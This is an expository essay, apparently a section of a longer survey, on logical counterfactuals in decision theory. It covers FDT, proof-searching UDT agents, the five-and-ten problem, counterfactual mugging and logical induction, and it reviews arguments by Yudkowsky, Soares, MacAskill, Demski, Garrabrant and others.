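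That graph is easy to draw because the description of the opponent mentions the agent. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a longer version of the same work, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) stress that a satisfactory theory must cover the connection between the agent's algorithm and *every* other algorithm, including those that correlate with it without mentioning it. For example, a program that adds 14 and 28 never refers to 6 × 7, but if we set the node for 6 × 7 to 43, we have to decide whether that program's answer also changes.

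Yudkowsky concedes that causal graphs are not obviously suited to this job. An arrow in a causal graph runs from cause to effect, as from the captain's signal to Bob's firing. When two mathematical statements imply each other, there is no comparable basis for choosing the arrow's direction. For a predictor that is nearly always right, Yudkowsky draws the arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, reasoning that changing Andy's computation would change the prediction, but changing the prediction would not change Andy. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc and would abandon it if it led anyone to imagine a world they could tell was inconsistent. The gaps listed in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* include computations that reason abstractly about other computations without simulating them exactly.

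Soares and Fallenstein also try to do without a graph, by having the agent search for proofs of what would follow from each action.

### An auditor with a separate proof

For example, we can add an abstract reasoner of this sort to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is perfect and simulates the agent. An auditor separately proves mathematically what the agent's decision function outputs, without running the function. The auditor seals the result in an envelope before the agent acts, and pays the agent $2,000,000 if the act differs from the sealed result.

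Suppose the agent actually one-boxes. The auditor's result is also "one box", so the agent receives $1,000,000 from the opaque box and nothing from the auditor. What the agent would have received by two-boxing depends on which computations the overwrite changes.

| What changes to "both boxes" | From the boxes | From the auditor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | $1,001,000 | $2,000,000 | $3,001,000 |
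| The act and the prediction | $1,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,001,000 |
| The act, the prediction and the auditor's result | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist would use the top row. An FDT agent would use the middle row if it recognised itself in the predictor's simulation but not in the auditor's proof. Two-boxing looks worse than one-boxing only in the bottom row.

The agent in the middle row has a reason to switch to two-boxing. But if it switches, its function returns "both boxes", and a correct proof would have shown that. The next table shows what the agent expects when the act and the prediction change together while the auditor's result stays fixed.

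| | Auditor's result: one box | Auditor's result: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| **Two-boxing** | $2,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent does better by two-boxing if it expects the envelope to contain "one box", and by one-boxing if it expects "both boxes". Settling on either choice gives it a reason to make the other, so neither choice is stable.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same criticism of causal decision theory with a problem called Death in Damascus. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death, who predicts everyone perfectly, will come for them tomorrow wherever they are. They can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000. A causal decision theorist who expects to stay assumes Death will be in Damascus and prefers Aleppo, but after deciding to flee, prefers Damascus. An agent that follows FDT treats Death's location as changing with its own, sees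 that it will die either way, and saves the $1,000 by staying. An FDT agent whose model leaves out the arrow to the auditor is in the same position as the causal decision theorist.

Some causal decision theorists, such as the philosopher James Joyce, advise an agent in this position to settle into a state of uncertainty in which both options look equally good. Let *q* be the probability that the auditor's result is "one box". Then

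one-boxing is worth 1,000,000 + 2,000,000(1 − *q*),

two-boxing is worth 1,000 + 2,000,000*q*,

and the two are equal when *q* is about 0.75. Each option then appears to be worth $1,500,500. But the agent can never receive more than $1,000,000, because its act and a correct proof about its act always match. Yudkowsky and Soares find a similar illusion in Damascus. A traveller who follows Joyce's advice chooses as if they had about an even chance of survival, and so wouldn't pay $1 for a truly random coin that would actually give them one.

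Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a game in which somebody keeps a copy of one particular agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. They consider the game unfair to that agent, which always loses though others may win. The auditor can't be dismissed as a trick of this kind, because the proof is always about whoever is playing, and no agent of any kind ever collects the $2,000,000.

In this example the mistake is easy to correct because the description specifies what the auditor does. We add the equation "auditor's result = output", and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. But this equation covers only one auditor. Another might derive the output from a theorem about a large class of programs, and a third from a fact about some unrelated program. If the agent overlooks either of them, it will again wrongly expect a bonus.

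If we overwrite the output in only some of the programs that compute it, we will predict mismatches that never happen. A complete overwrite must reach every derivation of the output, including those that nobody has written down yet. These derivations rely on general laws of logic and arithmetic, on which nearly everything else depends. To change *all* the dependent things, we may have to change so much that the requirement to change *only* those things no longer keeps the rest of the world the same.

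### Is the difficulty only technical?

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical partly because mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims. Baron and colleagues made the same point about the Riemann hypothesis.

Yudkowsky's earlier account suggests a limit to this comparison. Until somebody proved Fermat's Last Theorem, people could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Now that a proof is available, supposing the theorem false quickly leads to a contradiction. Yudkowsky concludes that we may imagine an impossible world only if we can't see that it is impossible. This rule helps with the auditor if the agent knows that the proof is sound, because the agent can then see that its act and the auditor's result can't differ. But an agent that doesn't understand the auditor's methods sees no contradiction in the mismatch and still expects the bonus.

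Their other reason is that an agent only needs to answer questions like "How would this predictor's forecast change if my algorithm returned something else?", which doesn't require a theory of all impossible suppositions. People handle such questions fairly well. They notice when somebody is predicting them and consider how their choices bear on the prediction. This is good evidence that useful rules of thumb exist, which is all that Yudkowsky and Soares take it to show. It doesn't settle whether those rules approximate a correct general method.

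They also deny that an agent has to imagine a whole impossible world. They compare its hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which can be useful while leaving out almost everything. The note "output: both boxes; opaque box: empty; payoff: $1,000" contains no contradiction and needn't mention 14 + 28. Baron and colleagues similarly moved the leftover contradictions of their altered arithmetic away from the cicadas. This works as long as the contradictions stay where they don't matter. But the auditor affects the payoff, so the agent has to include the auditor in its notes, and it still has to know what to write there.

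Soares makes a bolder claim in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Yudkowsky developed FDT. The correspondent suspects that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. Soares agrees that these problems include inconsistent possibilities but thinks that every decision problem does. A deterministic agent will take exactly one action, so a full enough description of the situation rules out all the others. The question is then which impossibilities we should imagine. Soares thinks the power to decide is the power to create contradictions. We write a program that compares actions and returns the best one so that it would be contradictory for it to return a bad one.

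In one example from the exchange, a homeowner hears a rumour that their house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if there are no termites and the homeowner would pay, or if there are termites and the homeowner would refuse.

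| Homeowner's response to a letter | If there are termites | If there are no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pays | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Refuses | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

A homeowner who pays can receive the letter only if the house has no termites, while one who refuses can receive it only if the house has them. Neither response affects the termites, so paying only adds a cost, and Soares would refuse even after receiving the letter.

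We can treat the auditor the same way. The act, the prediction and the auditor's result can each be "one box" or "both boxes", which makes eight combinations. Only the two combinations in which all three match are consistent. They pay $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for taking both boxes. Five of the other six would pay more than $1,000,000, but the agent can't bring about any of them. The agent makes the $1,000 outcome inconsistent by one-boxing.

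This appealing picture of what a good decision achieves assumes that the agent can already tell which combinations are consistent. An agent that overlooks the link between its act and the auditor's proof keeps four combinations instead of two, so it faces the unstable table again. Soares acknowledges that researchers can respect such links in many simple cases but don't yet know how to do so in general.

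### What counts as the same computation?

*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018) includes objections from a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Several concern how far the supposition extends. Philosophers understand fairly well what it means to suppose that a particular event at a particular time had gone differently, but the supposition that FDT returns a certain output for a certain input is not limited to a particular place or time.

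It is also unclear which of the theory's other outputs stay the same. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one act for problem P and another for problem P′. If we cannot hold the recommendation for P′ fixed when we suppose a different one for P, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Schwarz objects to FDT's wide reach even within a single problem. In his example, someone is deciding whether to have children and knows that parenthood would make them miserable, though they would rather exist miserably than not exist. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, their father would probably have had none, and they wouldn't exist. So FDT recommends having children. Someone in the same position who follows causal decision theory stays childless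 and has a much better life.

The father's decision depends on the same function, so the "all" in Yudkowsky and Soares's requirement covers it, and the graph isn't missing an arrow. Schwarz thinks the resulting advice is bad, but Yudkowsky and Soares already accept similar advice in Newcomb's problem. Even if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, they recommend leaving the $1,000 behind, because an agent that would take it would probably not have found the million. The dispute here is over whether an agent *should* overwrite its function everywhere, not whether it can. Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still obey the laws of probability under such a supposition, and asks why the agent couldn't suppose that it was a different kind of agent.

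In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) argues that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. Imagine a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours doesn't and omits it wherever ours shows one. If the sign means what it means to us, the calculator works out each sum and then returns the negative of the answer. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, it computes exactly what ours does. The circuits are the same on both readings, so they don't determine which algorithm the calculator runs. MacAskill argues that whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how we choose to read its symbols, so FDT would recommend one-boxing on one reading and two-boxing on another.

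The minus signs alone may not matter much, because the two results can look different and still depend on the same thing, which is what FDT needs. Anyone who sees −7336 on the foreign calculator can infer that ours shows 7336, whatever the foreign sign means. A graph could have one node for the sum, an arrow to each display, and a change of sign along one of the arrows. Overwriting the node would then change both displays.

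MacAskill expects the trouble to return for any account of dependence. Most accounts of when a physical process carries out a computation rely on matching the states of the process with the steps of a program. There are usually many ways to match them, so one process may carry out many programs at once. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm. If the agent then supposed a different output, it would have to suppose a different economy too, and that could affect which choice looked better for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

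A stricter standard has the opposite problem, because most ways of predicting people don't use anything like their algorithm. For example, Scottish people might tend to one-box and English people to two-box, and the predictor might only ask where the agent is from. Or the predictor might paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that the agent will find it hard to leave behind. MacAskill thinks that FDT would most naturally treat these correlations like the one between smoking and cancer, and so recommend two-boxing. In a comment to MacAskill, Abram Demski suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

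FDT also has to draw a line between a predictor and a mere cause. Suppose a lesion tends to make people one-box and also, by some physical process, puts money in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Suppose the process then becomes slightly more complicated at each step, until it is a person who examines the lesion, works out what the agent will do, and fills the box accordingly. FDT presumably now recommends one-boxing. One of these tiny physical changes must therefore have reversed the recommendation, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

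MacAskill also considers the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Either mathematics would be radically different there, or every mathematical statement would be true, by the principle of explosion. The laws of nature rely on mathematics, so such a world would have no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. An agent that pictured this world whenever it considered a different output would learn nothing about the boxes.

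Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they don't look for the nearest world. They set the value of one node in a graph and change only the nodes downstream of it, so the atoms stay where they are. But the atoms stay there only because whoever drew the graph left out the arrows from arithmetic to physics and kept the one from the agent's function to the predictor. MacAskill thinks that without an account of which arrows belong in the graph, FDT is less a new decision theory than "a promissory note".

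## What if the reasoner can work out the true output itself?

An agent that knows its own code may be able to prove what its decision function returns. Its own deductions can then contradict its suppositions, even without a twin or auditor. If it supposes that it takes both boxes and can also prove that it takes one, it holds two conflicting values for the same output, like the 43 and 42 in the 6 × 7 program. But it still needs to suppose that it takes both boxes in order to compare the two choices.

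### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that finds the best action by looking for proofs. It is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which is closely related to FDT. The algorithm receives a description of the environment and the code of a program within it, then proceeds as follows.

1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and start with the best.
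2. Go through the program's possible actions. For each one, ask whether there is a proof that if the program returns this action, the environment produces this outcome.
3. Return the first action that has such a proof. If none has, move on to the next outcome.
4. If the outcomes run out, return the first action in alphabetical order.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can also describe programs, because code can be written as numbers.

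In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The algorithm finds no proof that either action yields 3, because the twin would choose the same action. It then tries 2, finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and returns "cooperate".

A proof about the environment can take into account a twin whose code is in another programming language, or an auditor who derives the agent's output from a general theorem. Nobody has to point out the agent's copies or draw a graph. This is an advantage over FDT, whose graphs somebody has to complete by hand.

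The algorithm must also know when no proof exists, which no ordinary program can always determine. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that answers such questions. They find this forgivable because they want to define the best action, not write a practical program. A more serious limitation is that the algorithm can recognise a good action only if its outcome is provable. The outcome may not be provable if the environment involves chance, or if other agents are searching for proofs about the algorithm.

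Even when every proof is available, the algorithm can give a wrong answer. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an environment in which the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. In the logic of these proofs, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false. Anyone who reads the code can prove that the program doesn't return Med. So they can also prove that if it returns Med, the outcome is 3, even though Med leads to 2. By the principle of explosion, they can prove any other outcome for Med too.

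| If the program returns … | outcome 3 | outcome 2 | outcome 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | provable | provable | provable |
| **Med** | provable | provable | provable |
| **Low** | not provable | not provable | provable |

The algorithm begins with outcome 3. If it checks Med before High, it finds a proof and returns Med as the best action, although Med leads to outcome 2. If it checks High first, it gets the right answer only because of the order.

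The same failure can occur in a program that compares its options, as well as in one that never chooses anything. One might object that the question makes no sense for the second kind of program. In the longer version of their paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys problems for agents that are part of the world they reason about. In one example, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The world is a program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent is also a program. It knows both programs, and its own looks roughly like this.

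```
1   search for a proof of some statement of the form
      "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y"
      where x is greater than y
2   if the search succeeds, take $5
3   if it runs out of time, take $10
```

If the agent has enough time, the search succeeds and the agent always takes the $5, even though $10 is more. The proof concerns this statement, P: "If I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0."

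1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The search will find it.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take $5.
4. It will then get $5, so the first half of P is true.
5. It will not take $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
6. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent knows its own code, so it can go through these steps itself. By Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

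Every step of this reasoning is valid, though it sounds circular. The agent rejects the $10 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. In the logician's sense of "if", that statement is true because the agent rejects the $10. Further thought won't correct the mistake, since the proof contains no false step. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. As with the program that always returns Low, any statement about what happens if the program takes an action is true when the program doesn't take it. Here, though, the agent's belief about the action is also the reason it doesn't take it.

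Step 2 is open to question. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, an online discussion, objects that the argument assumes one particular search will succeed just because a proof exists. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, agrees that this step isn't always available. If it were, a similar argument would prove that an agent that looks for the payoff of each action separately also takes the $10, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. For the step to work, the agent needs to know something about the order of its search, such as that it would find "if I take $10, I get $0" before any other statement about the $10. So not every agent that searches for proofs falls into the trap.

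Demski and Garrabrant also admit to cheating slightly, because their agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. An agent that treats both actions the same way could search for proofs of what each action yields, shortest first, and take the better action. It would take the $10, because the ordinary proofs are very short. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is harder to predict, the ordinary proofs get longer while the spurious ones hardly change, so the agent finds a spurious one first.

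Someone else can also supply the proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes an agent that receives a proof that a certain action is best, checks whether the proof is valid, and takes the action if it is. A malicious source can give the agent a spurious proof that passes this check, because every line is correct.

People don't seem to have this problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who knows they will take the $10 and tries to picture taking the $5. This person may think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but the thought does no harm because they still see that the $5 is worse. The formal agent's absurd thoughts are about the $10, which is the better option.

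### Taking the action one has ruled out

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm avoids the trap when the program it analyses is the algorithm itself. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that the algorithm doesn't return Med. It would then also prove that if the algorithm returns Med, the outcome is 3. The algorithm looks for outcome 3 first, so it would return either Med or an action it checks earlier that also has a proof of outcome 3. It can't return Med, because arithmetic would then have proved something false. If it returns an earlier action, the outcome is 3, because the "if" part of that action's proof is true. So either the algorithm gets the best outcome, or it can't rule out any action and finds only ordinary proofs.

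An older device has the same effect. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev developed it with Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the online forum LessWrong, and published it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three rules.

1. If there is a proof that you will not take some action, take it at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff such that there is a proof that the action leads to it.
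3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first rule "playing chicken with the universe." The rule is not as self-defeating as it looks. If the agent's system proves only truths, the agent never uses the rule, because using it would make a proved statement false.

In Newcomb's problem, the code of the world is enough to prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. Suppose the system could also prove that one-boxing yields $42. It could then prove that the agent doesn't one-box, because the two payoffs contradict each other. But by the first rule, the agent would then one-box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system therefore contains no proof of the $42 payoff, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and takes one box.

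We have just worked out that the agent one-boxes, but the agent's own system can't prove this, because our argument assumes that the system is sound. The first rule only prevents the agent's own proofs from deriving a contradiction from the supposition "I take both boxes". It doesn't make the supposition true or even possible, and a reasoner with stronger assumptions can still derive the contradiction.

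Benson-Tilsen shows why both methods work. Supposing that the agent takes an action it has ruled out implies every payoff, so the agent credits that action with whichever payoff it looks for first. If it first looks for $5 from the $5 bill and $0 from the $10 bill, Benson-Tilsen's theorem implies that it takes the $5. If it looks for the highest possible payoff first, as Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm does, any action it has ruled out looks as good as an action can, so ruling out the best action no longer deters the agent from taking it. For agents with an oracle and a known search order of this kind, Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result in every world.

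This protection has drawbacks. Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm still gives wrong answers about other programs, such as the one that always returns Low. Slepnev's agent can't use the second rule if some action has no provable payoff, which often happens in games between different programs. Benson-Tilsen finds the first rule unsatisfactory because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. Both methods also assume an oracle.

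### When the alternative has probability zero

An agent can use probabilities instead of proofs, and evaluate each action by asking what it should expect *given* that it takes that action. The probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent has worked out that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is 0. The probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10 is also 0, so the conditional probability of getting $10 if it takes the $10 is 0/0, which is undefined. The impossible action therefore has no defined payoff, whereas with logic the agent could prove any payoff for it. This is hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, including the truth about what the agent's code returns.

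With a little uncertainty, the fraction is defined but may still mislead. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path has $5, the right path has $10, and the damage would cost the agent $100. Given that it goes right, the agent expects to lose $90, so it goes left, which keeps its probability of going right tiny. Soares and Fallenstein add that such an agent, given that it takes the better action, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. The calculation correctly describes a local overwrite, but, as with the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent is not deciding about a hardware fault.

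Experience may not correct the error either. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent whose beliefs come from a market in which traders bet on mathematical statements. One trader stakes all its money on the claim that a certain action would turn out badly. The agent believes the market price and avoids the action. The bet was conditional on the action, so the false claim is never tested, and the trader gets its money back and can place the same bet in the next round.

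One remedy is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to foresee these trials, or it may treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its usual choices. One way to keep the trials unpredictable is to have the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure what it will do, which resembles Slepnev's first rule.

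But an action can have different results when it is an occasional surprise than when it is the agent's normal behaviour. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read the applicant's code. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may excuse it as a one-off, so the random trials can make stealing look profitable. If the code made the applicant steal routinely, the interviewer would see that and distrust the applicant. The trials show what happens when one run has an unusual output, but not what happens when the function itself has a different output and the interviewer has read the function's code.

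### A bet on a digit of pi

So far the logical fact has been the agent's own output. In other problems, someone asks the agent to act on a supposition about a different logical fact, which the agent can also check.

In counterfactual mugging, an honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 after tails. An agent that has seen the coin land tails gains nothing by paying, but before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950. UDT recommends paying because it follows the policy that looked best in advance.

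Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, where an even digit counts as tails. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for $100. Unlike the result of a coin toss, the digit could not have been different, so an agent that computes it learns that it could never have received the $10,000.

The predictor faces a similar difficulty when the digit is odd, as the next one is (it is 5). To decide whether to pay the $10,000, it must find out what the agent would do if this digit were even. Suppose the agent's program is

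```
if digit 10,001 of pi is even, pay $100
```

The program pays nothing when run normally. Nesov's predictor copies the program and replaces the test "digit 10,001 of pi is even" with "true". The edited copy pays, so the agent receives $10,000. Nesov stresses that this involves no contradiction, because the edit doesn't change pi. It produces a different but valid program, much like the edited multiplication routine.

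Redundant computation can expose the edit. Suppose the agent computes the digit by two methods and refuses to pay if they disagree. If the predictor replaces only the first result, the copy gets "even" from one method and "odd" from the other and refuses to pay, which costs the agent $10,000. The predictor therefore has to find every place where the program works out the digit. Nesov acknowledges that the test might not be a separate expression and could be spread through scrambled machine code, but thinks that the meaning of the question determines what to change. On this view, making 1 an even number would take the same kind of changes, but many more of them.

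According to a reply to Nesov's post, "what would you do if 1 were even?" has no objective answer, and neither does the same question about the digit, because the result depends on how the predictor chooses to edit the code. But "what would you do if somebody *told* you that the digit was even?" has a definite answer, which anyone can find by running the program on that input.

Another reply gives a reason to pay that doesn't require pi to be different. When the agent's calculation returns "even", the digit may really be even, or the agent may be the predictor's edited copy. If it can't tell which, it should act as if it doesn't know the digit, and pay. This works only if the edit is thorough, because a copy that recomputed the digit and got "odd" would know that something had altered its code.

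*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a later post by Slepnev, gives a more general argument for paying. An AI that can't yet compute the millionth digit of pi has to write a program that will play the game for it and will be able to compute the digit. The AI must decide now whether the program should pay, which is equivalent to choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers odd and even equally likely, it should take the bet. The program will then pay even when it has a proof that the digit is even and this is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

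This is a good reason for the AI to write such a program, since it really doesn't know the digit. It is less clear why an agent that made no such commitment should pay once it knows the digit. As noted in the discussion of Slepnev's post, nobody would have committed to pay if the "coin" had been whether 1 equals 1, because the answer was obvious from the start. The choice of digit matters too, because a predictor that knows pi could pick only even digits and collect $100 every time. Nesov rules this out by stipulating that the predictor's decision to play doesn't depend on the digit.

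One participant in that discussion argues that the problem isn't well defined. Suppose the digit is odd, and the predictor asks whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even *and the agent had checked this*. A correct check would have shown that the digit was odd. If we suppose that the check malfunctioned, we are asking how the agent behaves when its reasoning is faulty. Another participant concedes that the predictor has to evaluate an impossible supposition just as the agent does, so stating the problem looks about as hard as solving it.

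Nesov leaned towards paying in 2009 but leaned against it in the later discussion. An agent that sees a coin land tails learns which of two possible situations it is in, and a policy of paying still benefits it in the other. If the agent instead computes a digit and finds that it is even, it learns that the digit isn't odd in any of the situations, so the policy is worth less than it seemed. Nesov doesn't know how an agent should weigh its earlier assessment against its later one, but tentatively thinks it shouldn't pay in this case.

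### A calculator against a proof

In 2011 Nesov separated the question of knowledge from the money with a thought experiment called Counterfactual Calculation. You are taking a test that asks whether a complicated formula, Q, has an even or odd value. You have no idea, so you use a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it shows "even". A trustworthy predictor then asks you to consider the situation in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula on the same occasion. You may decide what the predictor writes on the test sheet in that situation. Should it be "even" or "odd"?

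One answer is "even", because Q is the same formula in both situations and you are 99% sure that its value is even. If it is, a calculator that shows "odd" has made a mistake. The other answer, which follows from UDT's approach, is "odd". Before you used the calculator, the best plan was to write whatever it showed, and your instruction takes effect only where it shows "odd".

Each answer is right 99% of the time, but in different sets of cases. Among 10,000 students with different formulas, half of them even, the calculators show "even" to 5,000, and 4,950 of these have an even formula. If the predictor changes these 5,000 displays to "odd", 4,950 of the students should still write "even". If it instead passes their instructions to the 5,000 students whose calculators showed "odd" without interference, 4,950 of those should write "odd".

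Suppose you work out Q yourself and prove that its value is even. For those who answered "even", this settles the question. Nesov supposes that your own method fails only once in a trillion, while an old calculator in the other situation fails once in ten. By the reasoning behind the answer "odd", you should still trust the old calculator there. Nesov suggests that knowledge, even of logical facts, may apply only to the situation that produced it. No proof is absolutely certain, and the test-taker in the other situation can rely only on the calculator.

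Defenders of the answer "odd" think the predictor can offer you control over a situation in which Q is odd. Critics reply that if Q is even, no such situation exists unless we mean a different formula. The answer "odd" is easier to defend when you don't know Q's value, because your calculator may be the one that is wrong. Once you have proved that Q is even, answering "odd" requires you to give weight to a situation that your proof rules out.

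It also matters where the supposed change occurs. If the predictor alters only the display, that is a local overwrite, and a test-taker who repeated the calculation on paper would get "even" and discover the error. If the predictor repairs a fault inside the calculator, "odd" is correct and your own calculator was wrong. If Q itself is supposed to be odd, the calculation on paper must also give "odd", and it is unclear which of its steps would change, as with 6 × 7 = 43.

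## Can the contradiction be contained?

If 6 × 7 were 43, a reasoner could still add 7 six times and get 42. The two results contradict each other, and by the principle of explosion any statement follows. Several proposals keep the false product but limit what follows from it. They stop the reasoner before it reaches the contradiction, forbid some of the inferences that lead there, or change what "6 × 7 is 43" means.

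### Trusting the shorter proof

Contradictions take work to find. If 6 × 7 is 43, it follows in a step or two that 6 × 7 + 1 is 44. Proving that 6 × 7 + 1 is 43 takes longer, because it requires doing the multiplication first. In 2015 Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, conjectured that if it takes much less work to prove that a supposition leads to some result than to prove that it leads to the opposite, that result is what would happen.

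*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, an online post about a later version of the idea, turns the comparison into a number:

value of a result = length of its shortest disproof / (length of its shortest proof + length of its shortest disproof)

The proofs may use the supposition as well as the ordinary axioms. A value near 1 means the result would hold, and a value near 0 means it would not.

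Suppose it takes 12 steps to work out that 6 × 7 is 42, and one more to notice the conflict with the supposed 43. The proof that 6 × 7 + 1 is 44 takes 2 steps and the disproof takes 14, so its value is 14/16, or about 0.88. Once the contradiction appears at step 13, the principle of explosion gives a proof at step 14 that 9 is prime. But if 9 = 3 × 3 gives a disproof in 4 steps, the value of "9 is prime" is only 4/18, or about 0.22.

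Recomputing the product doesn't change these values, because their calculation already includes the refutation. But an easy refutation limits how close any value can get to 0 or 1. Here, any statement has both a proof and a disproof of at most 14 steps, so every value lies between 1/15 and 14/15. If the shortest refutation took a million steps, a result with a ten-step proof could have a value above 0.9999. The post accepts this difference. A mathematician could say much about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, but little about what would follow from a simple false sum.

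But mathematicians have sometimes reasoned well from assumptions that were easy to refute. Early set theory included the assumption that every property defines a set, until Bertrand Russell asked whether the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself. Either answer implies the other. The contradiction takes only a few lines to derive, but mathematicians had used the theory mostly coherently before they noticed it. The post concedes that its formula doesn't capture this.

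The result also depends on which facts the proofs can start from. A system that has a table of sums can look up 14 + 28 and get 42. Another system might have 2 × 7 = 14 and 4 × 7 = 28 in its table but have to add large numbers by counting. It would reach 43 before 42, by rewriting 14 + 28 as 2 × 7 + 4 × 7, which is 6 × 7. The two systems would give different answers about what else changes if 6 × 7 is 43, although they have the same arithmetic.

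Even a much shorter proof can give the wrong answer. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent in the following world, whose payoffs we can read as dollars.

```
if the agent returns 1:
    pay $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, otherwise $0
if the agent returns 2:
    pay $5
```

The agent returns 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that returning 1 yields $10, and otherwise returns 2. We would expect 1 to yield $10, since arithmetic is consistent. But arithmetic can prove that it yields $0:

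1. Suppose the agent returns 1 and gets $10.
2. Since it got $10, arithmetic is consistent.
3. Since it returned 1, arithmetic must prove that returning 1 yields $10.
4. Arithmetic can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent returns 1. It therefore proves that the agent gets $10, and so that arithmetic is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, which contradicts line 2.

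So if the agent returns 1, it gets $0. Arithmetic has no proof of the opposite, so Garrabrant's conjecture endorses this answer.

Line 3 causes the trouble by inferring the action's cause from the action. In the firing squad, we avoided this by removing the equation that connected Bob's shot to the captain's signal. Comparing proof lengths doesn't remove any connection. The later version repairs this example by adding the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom. The $10 then follows from the code in a few steps, while the proof of $0 has to include Gödel's theorem. But an update at the top of the post reports a counterexample to the later version too.

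### Betting on products nobody has worked out

A reasoner that hasn't yet multiplied 6 by 7 can treat the answer as uncertain. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that nobody has proved or disproved. *Logical Induction* (2016) introduced this method. Each statement has a price between 0 and 1, like a share that will be worth 1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell these shares while a slow process proves more theorems.

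One can use a conditional price, which works like a conditional probability, to find out what would follow if 6 × 7 were 43. It is the price of "6 × 7 is 43 and the result holds" divided by the price of "6 × 7 is 43". Here are invented prices, with "14 + 28 is 43" as the result.

| | 6 × 7 is 43 | 6 × 7 is 43 and 14 + 28 is 43 | Conditional price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early** | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
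| **Later** | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| **After a small purchase** | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |

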